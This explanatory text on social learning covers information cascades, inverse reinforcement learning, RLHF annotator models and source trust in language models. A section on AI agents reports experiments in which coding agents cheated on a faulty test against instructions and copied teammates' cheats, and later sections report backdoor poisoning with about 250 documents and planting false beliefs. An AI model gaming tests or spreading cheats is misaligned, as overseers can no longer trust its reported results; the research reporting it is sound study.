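The third person sees both of them go to Alba's, so she puts the probability that it is better at 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.75. A tip for Bruno's would lower this only to 0.57, so she goes to Alba's whatever her tip was. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he goes to Alba's too, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

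If the first two people choose different cafés, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh. But a cascade nearly always begins soon, and about 25 per cent of cascades lead to the worse café. The crowd would do much better if people could see one another's tips:

| Place in the queue | Chance of a wrong choice if people see only choices | Chance of a wrong choice if people also see tips |
|---|---|---|
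| 1st | 30% | 30% |
| 3rd | 26% | 22% |
| 11th | 25% | 8% |
| 101st | 25% | about 0.001% |

Once a cascade starts, a rational person goes to Alba's whether or not it is better. The likelihood of that action is then 1 under both hypotheses, so it cancels, as it did for the tourist who chose his café at random.

Everyone in this queue is rational and has some knowledge, and nobody wants to mislead anyone. But they choose for their own benefit, without considering what the people behind them will learn. If the third person had a tip for Bruno's and wanted to help, she could tell the others. She could also go to Bruno's, which would inform them as long as they knew she was following her tip, but would lower her chance of getting the better coffee from 57 to 43 per cent.

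A slightly better-informed first person can make things worse. If her tip is 71 per cent accurate and everyone else's is 70 per cent accurate, the second person always defers to her, which starts the cascade, and the whole crowd is right 71 per cent of the time. If her tip is slightly less accurate than the others', the second person follows his own, and everyone after him has more information.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they depend on the evidence of a few early people, however many join later. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when tips are 75 per cent accurate, the crowd ends up in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 98 per cent if an average of ten public pieces of evidence of the same quality appear for every 1,000 people. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a more serious example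 than coffee, in which patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

### Counting one opinion many times

People in a rational cascade know how little evidence it contains. The hundredth person at Alba's is still only about 75 per cent sure that it is better, before considering her own tip. Eyster and Rabin (2010) prove that whenever two possibilities start out equally likely, a rational learner has at most about a 1 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the wrong one. They also note that rational crowds reach the truth if people's actions reveal exactly how confident they are, or if someone occasionally has very strong private evidence.

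Eyster and Rabin then consider people who know that others have private information but forget that others copy too. If one of them sees ten people in a row go to Alba's, she treats their choices as ten independent tips and becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that Alba's is better. In this simple queue, she makes the same choices as a rational person, so the crowd still settles on the worse café a quarter of the time, but people are now nearly certain that they have chosen the better one.

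The mistake can also keep people from learning the truth when rational people would learn it. If each person announces a probability, the second person's announcement already includes the first person's evidence, so a naive third person counts that evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, about 11 per cent of naive crowds became certain of the wrong answer, although rational crowds with the same evidence always reach the truth eventually. Naive people can even do worse than if they had never seen anyone else. Three of them who take turns for ever, with new private evidence each time, may settle on a falsehood, even though any of them could learn the truth alone.

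To avoid double counting, a rational learner sometimes has to give an opinion negative weight. Suppose Ann announces her view, and then Ben and Cara, who have each heard only Ann, announce theirs. Someone who hears all three should add Ben's view to Cara's and subtract Ann's, because her evidence is already included in both. This works exactly if they state their beliefs as the logarithm of the odds. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a 2014 result by Eyster and Rabin that in almost all settings rational people should imitate others only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite of what some of them did. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin doubt that real people fully correct for the repetition.

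People can also make too little use of what others do. In an experiment reported in *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021), participants made worse decisions when they learned from other people's choices than when they received equally informative signals. Further tests suggested that participants were often unsure how the others behaved and so couldn't tell what a choice revealed.

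### Small mistakes about other people

A tiny mistake about other people's tastes can ruin learning from their choices. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study people who begin with some private evidence, then repeatedly meet others at random and see their choices, which depend on tastes as well as beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, everyone eventually learns the truth.

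In a simplified example of how this can fail, a film's quality lies between 0 and 100, and 30 per cent of genuine viewers recommend the film if people believe its quality is 30. Another 2 per cent of the population are paid promoters who always recommend it, but everyone believes the figure is 1 per cent.

Suppose the film's quality is 30 and people initially believe this. They find that 31.4 per cent of the people they meet recommend it, slightly more than they expected, so they raise their estimate to 30.7. The error would stop there if the recommenders' opinions were fixed, but genuine viewers now recommend the film slightly more often, so people again hear more recommendations than they expected and raise their estimate further. After 100 rounds, they put the film's quality at 75, and after 300 rounds at 97. The estimate approaches 100 however good or bad the film is, because people are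 now learning only from one another's opinions.

Frick and colleagues prove that, whatever the true mix of tastes, an arbitrarily small misperception of it can make everyone certain of the same answer regardless of the truth. Only particular misperceptions do this. Others make people settle on one of a few answers, and which one depends only roughly on the truth.

The result also depends on there being many possible answers. If the film's quality could only be 30 or 70, a recommendation rate of 31.4 per cent would fit 30 much better, and nobody would change their mind. New private evidence helps too. In the film example, the estimate would settle at about 36 if 10 per cent of genuine viewers always judged the film correctly for themselves, and at about 65 if only 1 per cent did.

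In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) prove a more reassuring result for crowds that choose between two possible answers and see all earlier choices. The crowd almost surely learns the right answer if some people always act on their own evidence and everyone's picture of the others is close enough to the truth. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to these independent people. They report that without such people, learning from public choices can break down even with a finite number of answers, and that having very few of them gives only weak protection.

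*Learning about informativeness* (2024) describes a 2023 result by Arieli and colleagues that people who slightly underestimate the quality of others' information may do better as a group, with only a finite number of them choosing wrongly on average. This is probably because they rely on their own evidence for longer, so others can learn more from their choices.

### When copying is free

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a population without making it more successful on average. This is now called Rogers' paradox.

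For example, suppose the right crop is worth 10 to a farmer and any other is worth nothing. Testing finds the right crop but costs 4, so a farmer who tests earns 6. A farmer who copies pays nothing and plants what a random farmer in the previous generation planted. In one generation out of ten, conditions change and the old crop becomes worthless.

If almost everyone tests, a copier has the right crop 90 per cent of the time and earns 9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, whose crops may be out of date. When 83 per cent of farmers are copiers, a copier has the right crop only 60 per cent of the time and earns 6, the same as a tester. Copying then stops spreading, and the average farmer is no better off than if nobody had copied.

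Farmers can escape the paradox by copying selectively. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed that individuals copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. If all the farmers do this and can spot a failing crop at no cost, they pay for testing in only one generation out of ten and earn 9.6 on average.

Copying can benefit the copier even when it is no quicker than trial and error. In 2010 Luke Rendell and colleagues published the results of a computer tournament with 104 competing strategies. In each round, a simulated individual could try out a new behaviour, observe someone else's or use one it already knew, while the payoffs changed over time. Individuals using the winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others, and gave less weight to older information. The strategy worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they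 knew, so even someone copying at random saw mostly good behaviours. Copiers benefited from others' sensible choices without reasoning about anyone's goals or beliefs. Still, a strategy can win a tournament like this without raising the average success of a population that adopts it.

### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can copy bad conduct as well as wrong answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which ran on six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Each agent also had instructions not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test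 required.

Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Lone agents also cheated more when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, with 30 out of 68 doing so.

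A teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, and the label suggests that the system allows it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its description in the record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Apparent permission therefore made agents more likely to copy the cheat, but many used the method without it.

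Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds if honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating sometimes lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

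Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

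The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one of 100 agents trying to prove mathematical statements discovered that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Copying is harder to measure outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found cheats on a message board, and notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

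Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by speaking up, especially early. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 out of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat they saw was unlabelled, but 82 per cent did when the system had already accepted it.

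## Learning what people want from their choices

When Bob pressed both buttons, the learner used his wish for the light to infer how the box worked. A machine meant to help Bob often has the opposite problem. It may have an exact description of what the buttons do but still have to infer whether he wants the light on.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. If R is a possible reward function and a is what the person did in situation s, the usual calculation is

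P(R | a, s) ∝ P(a | R, s) P(R), with P(a | R, s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect under R if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The second formula is softmax choice with Q in place of U.

Developers rely on the same formula when they train language models on people's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the dominant way of making language models serve human goals. Annotators rank possible answers to a prompt. Developers use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model to make it more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

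To get from rankings to scores, the developers need a theory of how annotators choose. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard one. If answers A and B deserve scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))).

This is softmax choice between two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Developers usually fix β at one value for all annotators and comparisons.

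### What β decides

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. What this implies about her preferences depends on β:

| Assumed β | What her choices imply |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tea is worth 0.5 more to her than coffee |
| 1 | Tea is worth 1 more |
| 0.5 | Tea is worth 2 more |
| 0 | Nothing, because she would choose at random whatever she liked |
| −1 | Coffee is worth 1 more |

As long as β is positive, a mistake about its size changes only how strong her preferences appear, and we still infer that she prefers tea, but a mistake about its sign reverses the preferences we infer.

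The learner can't work out the sign of β by watching more choices. Suppose it starts with no idea which drink she prefers, and is 90 per cent sure that β is positive. However many times it sees her choose tea, it will never be more than 90 per cent sure that she prefers tea. The learner had the same problem with the three advisers whose answers could all have been reversed.

A negative β seems absurd for someone choosing a drink, but people can consistently choose badly when decisions are harder. An investor who keeps buying shares when they are expensive and selling them when they are cheap behaves a little like someone who wants to lose money.

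### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes far beyond the sign of one parameter. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her wishes into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

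For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour, which proves the theorem.

Consider a woman who climbs the stairs to her office every morning, although there is a lift. These explanations all fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
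| To keep fit, though she also likes comfort | Fairly rationally, with some ordinary biases |
| To do exactly what she does, in every situation | Perfectly rationally |
| To avoid everything she does | Perfectly anti-rationally, always taking the worst option |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed rule that tells her what to do |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. The rational version has a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational version has -1 in place of 1. Watching her longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

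A robot meant to help her therefore can't be sure of doing well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost by not taking the best course of action. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible under some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this preference doesn't rule out the theory that the woman hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and find that degenerate explanations like this one do very well.

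Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour also describe it, since running the planner on the reward function outputs what she does. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. Each degenerate explanation is that description plus a line or two of code, so it is close to the shortest possible.

The sensible explanation of a shopper's choices probably needs more information, because it has to separate what she wants from what she does by mistake and include the size of each mistake. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of the shopper's bids for chocolate would have to include how much of each bid reflects her taste for it and how much reflects the number. Her behaviour doesn't contain this information,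 and people from different cultures can judge the same behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it.

Simplicity provably can't distinguish a sensible explanation of a person's choices from one that reverses her goals. If a planner p and a reward function R explain what she does, so do −p and −R, where −p pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The second explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer.

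Both arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation can be written as a single character, but this would only move the missing assumptions into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation or from a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Davidson's principle of charity is a similar assumption about people's beliefs.

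### Learning people's biases

Some normative assumptions are quite weak. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Softmax choice allows for random mistakes, but the student predictably underestimates how long papers take. A program that attributed his lateness to the wrong bias might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and try to make him do it again.

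The researchers trained a neural network to learn how a person plans, assuming that he plans the same way across similar tasks. To avoid the degenerate explanations, they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it learned his biases from those and inferred his goals in the rest. In the other, the network started as a rational planner and was then adjusted to fit his behaviour.

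They tested both on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward, averaged over all twelve, an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the goals the program inferred.

| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward |
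|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person follows softmax choice | 80% |
| It knows the person's goals in some tasks | 90% |
| The person is close to rational | 86% |
| None of these | 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from the theorem. The program with no starting assumption found an explanation that fitted people's behaviour but got their goals wrong. It learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, yet it was better at predicting what they would do. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly in grids with new walls, compared with 64 per cent for the program that started from rationality.

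Neural networks of the time also planned inaccurately. When the person really was rational, an exact calculation that assumed rationality obtained 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the learned planners obtained about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning people's biases. That loss reflected the limits of 2019's methods, but the theorem implies that some assumption is needed however good the networks become.

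### When irrational people are easier to read

A perfectly rational person's choices can reveal little about how strong her preferences are. If she prefers tea to coffee, she will choose tea every time, whether she likes it slightly better or much better. A softmax chooser with β = 1 picks tea 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more, so we can estimate how strongly she prefers tea from how often she chooses coffee.

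*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that a softmax chooser's behaviour can reveal arbitrarily more about her rewards than a rational person's. In some situations, the rational person's behaviour reveals nothing and the softmax chooser's reveals everything. Biases can also make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver also merged if she cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by going off the road if she cared a lot. A robot that knew how far ahead each driver planned got about half of the available information from the short-sighted driver and almost none from the other.

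This works only if the robot knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had a program treat people with various biases as softmax choosers, its beliefs about their goals could become less accurate than before it observed them. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. All the people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the program's conclusions.

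### A human with a reason to teach

So far, the person has acted as if nobody were watching. But someone who owns a helpful robot would like it to understand her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. If she wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring it to her rather than to want coffee itself.

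In one example, a human makes two items of stationery while a robot watches, and the robot then makes a large batch. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, which are worth 1. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her.

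She does better by making one of each. The robot then concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth a total of 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. When both players understand this, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working for herself would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

An expert who simply does a task well is not always the best teacher of it, even for a robot designed to learn from experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator who went straight to the best spot on the map taught the robot little beyond where that spot was. A demonstrator who also visited another good area taught it more about the whole map, and across 500 random maps the robot earned more reward after demonstrations of this kind.

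They also varied how rational the robot expected the demonstrator to be, and it did best with a value in the middle. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same path, so the demonstrator couldn't tell it which one was hers.

In the navigation task, the robot still interpreted the lesson as ordinary behaviour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) added a robot that expects to be taught, using the teacher and learner equations from the earlier section. In its simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she can't tell it otherwise. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot expects her to make her wishes clear, it infers that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, so it helps with the soup. A robot that thinks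 she is just cooking misjudges what she wants.

With four possible recipes, the table shows how often the pair cooked the right one:

| The human's β | Robot treats her as just cooking | She teaches and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Cooperation helps a robot little when the person it is learning from acts erratically, because the robot can't tell which actions are meant as signals and which are mistakes. The person and the robot also need to share a convention for what the signals mean, as any teacher and learner do.

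Calculating these strategies was slow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation exponentially and applied their method to larger problems, where the simulated human still chose to teach.

### Which mistake costs more

People don't say whether they are teaching, so a robot can mistake a teacher for a "literal" human, who is only doing her task, or a literal human for a teacher. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse.

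In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human uses either one with equal probability, while a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone on the pavement. The probability that the grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if the robot takes her literally, and to 0 if it thinks she is teaching. If she was just walking to work, a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain, without good reason, that the grass is forbidden.

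Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game where the two players share a payoff. If U(human, robot) is that payoff, then

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching).

A literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, and a teaching robot is the best partner for a teaching human. Because a teaching human adapts to the literal robot, they do at least as well with it as a literal human does. So a robot that takes a teaching human literally does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal human for a teacher.

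They then used real demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which only some people were trying to teach. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was correct. With people who were playing for themselves, the robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal robot, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, it did no better with people who were trying to teach, and its accuracy was slightly lower.

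Part of the reason is that 30 per cent of the people asked to teach behaved more like the literal model. In simulations, this mix of people reduced the teaching robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. The mix doesn't explain the whole gap, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A model that predicted people's paths much better made no difference to the robot's guesses about their goals. Milli and Dragan show that a better model of behaviour can even make such guesses worse. Inferring a goal depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another, and a model can get the overall frequencies of actions right while getting these ratios wrong.

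### Small errors in the model of choice

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied when a slightly wrong model of people is guaranteed to lead to only slightly wrong conclusions about what they want. The guarantee holds if only the size of β is wrong, because that just changes the scale of the inferred preferences. They proved that it doesn't hold for most other errors.

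One of these errors is misjudging how patient someone is. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a point of reward one step from now is worth 0.9 points today. It could then add two entries to its estimate of a person's reward function: a gain of 900,000 points for entering a certain room, and a loss of 1,000,000 for leaving it at the next step. These cancel exactly under its assumption, so the estimate fits her behaviour as well as before. But if the right figure is 0.91, the two entries add up to a loss of 10,000 points. A robot that used this estimate with the right figure would accept large losses to avoid a room that she doesn't mind entering.

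The same thing can happen if the algorithm is slightly wrong about how the world responds to actions, or records behaviour slightly inaccurately. A person who chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time looks almost the same as one who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time, but an algorithm that assumes softmax choice infers that they have opposite preferences.

These are worst cases. An algorithm that could not assign enormous rewards that cancel each other out would avoid the mistake about the room. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions as one remedy, but it is hard to do this without excluding the correct one.

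Perfect softmax choice also requires a person to know exactly how good every action is before she makes her random errors, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. Someone who is still learning a game doesn't know this. The paper shows that an observer can recover the preferences of a learner who eventually plays well if her choices also reveal something about how she ranks the options she likes less. Learning to play well isn't enough by itself, because a good player may stop showing what she thinks of bad moves.

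### Annotators who make mistakes

Annotators have the same biases as everyone else. Horter and colleagues use a famous example in which people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators reward answers that contain this error, a language model will learn to make it too.

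Their remedy is to give each comparison its own β. Another language model estimates the probability D that a bias affected the annotator's choice, and the new value is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (t − D))),

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks sound gets a β near 1, and a suspicious one gets a β near 0, so it has little effect on the scores. The researchers tested this on questions about common biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained in this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

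This β can't go below 0, so the method can give a biased choice little or no weight but can't reverse it. The language model that looks for biases tended to label the sound answer as the biased one for some biases. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find out when to reverse its labels, which no amount of unchecked data could have shown them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the more basic objection that many annotators have no real preference about the complicated moral questions that matter most, and answer only because they were asked. Such annotators resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's person with no preferences, whose behaviour still fits a reward function. The paper recommends checking whether annotators have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers.

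Errors in the scores matter more once developers optimise for them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without giving better answers, as a continuing problem.

### Annotators who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones. With β = 1, the formula gives short answers a score only 0.4 higher, the same gap as if every annotator were nearly indifferent. A model that maximises the score will still give everyone short answers, though 40 per cent of the annotators strongly dislike them.

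Sometimes no set of scores can represent what annotators prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a, b, c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent of the time, and c to b 64 per cent of the time. No set of scores can match all three preferences, so the formula can only approximate them. By one reasonable measure, annotators prefer a and b to c and d, but the best-fitting scores are lower on average for a and b than for c and d.

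### Annotators with an agenda

An annotator who knows how the developers will use her answers may have a reason to misreport her preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when annotators differ in ways the reward model's inputs don't capture, standard training combines their preferences much as a Borda count does. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last.

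Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and two others rank them B, A, C. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, A beats B by 8 points to 7. But if the two who prefer B lie and move A from second place to last, A drops to 6 points and B wins. Unlike the adversary behind malicious noise, who wants the learner to fail, these two annotators want it to serve them rather than the group.

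Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic annotator can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad result in the worst case. She does this by exaggerating her views about something nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either let one annotator decide everything or choose between two fixed options. Everyone else may hate what that one annotator chooses, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless.

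They get around this by assuming that the model can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently, and then taking the median of the annotators' preferences for each feature. Suppose five annotators would like answers of 100, 120, 150, 200 and 400 words. The average is 194, but the annotator who wants 400 can raise it to 400 by claiming to want 1,430. The median stays at 150 however much he exaggerates. In the full method, annotators may still gain slightly from misreporting, because the program estimates their preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

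Other researchers try to pay annotators for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that can make truthful answers the most profitable, even when nobody can check them immediately. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers platforms that keep retraining a model on workers' reports, such as navigation apps that ask drivers about traffic. It notes that earlier work on repeated training usually assumed a single, truthful worker.

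Developers can also test people without telling them. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), a user sees answers from two models, and the developers know which model is better. If she usually prefers the better model's answers, her other choices deserve more weight. The test gives the developers evidence about both the size and the sign of her β.

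## AI systems that learn from text, advice and partners

Before developers train a language model on people's preferences, they train it to predict text by millions of authors, some of whom are experts, some careless and some lying. This training rewards the model equally for predicting true and false sentences, so it gives no direct signal of which authors are reliable. But distinguishing reliable authors from unreliable ones could still improve the model's predictions. An accurate encyclopedia article about a town makes it easier to predict what newspapers and travel guides will write about it, while a hoax helps predict very little else.

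### Reliable and unreliable authors

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns which sources to trust. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a small language model on definitions of the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one always used for true definitions and the other for false ones. The model was also trained on questions and answers about the aliases, including one showing that xyz was a queen, so it could learn which string was reliable.

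The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new alias better if the definition had begun with the reliable string. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned.

The effect was small but grew with model size. The model also learned some of the unreliable source's claims. When the strings were right 95 per cent of the time instead of always, it mistakenly relied more on a definition's string than on whether the definition fitted the answers it had seen, like a person who believes a trusted friend over the evidence.

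Later work with more realistic text found much less sensitivity to the source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to whether the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

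Who seemed to have written the documents mattered far less than whether they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. The claim's plausibility mattered too. The model kept repeating the claim about the baking temperature when questioned, but it often dropped more absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model's prior affected what it learned, but its action likelihood hardly depended on who seemed to be writing.

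The two results are compatible. In the earlier experiment, the model could learn from each source's track record by comparing its statements with other evidence. In the later one, a famous name was only a sign of credibility, and no document contradicted the others.

### How few documents it takes

A learner that believes most of what it reads is easy to deceive with planted text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, while 100 were not reliably enough. The number needed was about the same for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only about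 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

This is compatible with the theory of malicious noise, by which an adversary with so small a share of the data can force an error rate of less than two in a million, because that figure is an average over the kind of examples the learner normally encounters. Ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so a model can be right nearly everywhere and still fail every time the phrase appears. The adversary supplied all the training text that contains the phrase, and adding more honest text doesn't dilute it, because honest authors never use the phrase.

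Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers didn't establish whether so few documents would be enough to affect much larger models or produce more complicated behaviour. Still, the finding means that an attacker doesn't need to control more documents just because developers train a model on more text.

### Taking advice from a dog

Once a model is in use, it also has to judge what users, web pages and other programs tell it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a suggestion changes a model's answers. They asked small models each multiple-choice question hundreds of times, with and without a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)", to estimate how much the sentence changed the probability of each answer.

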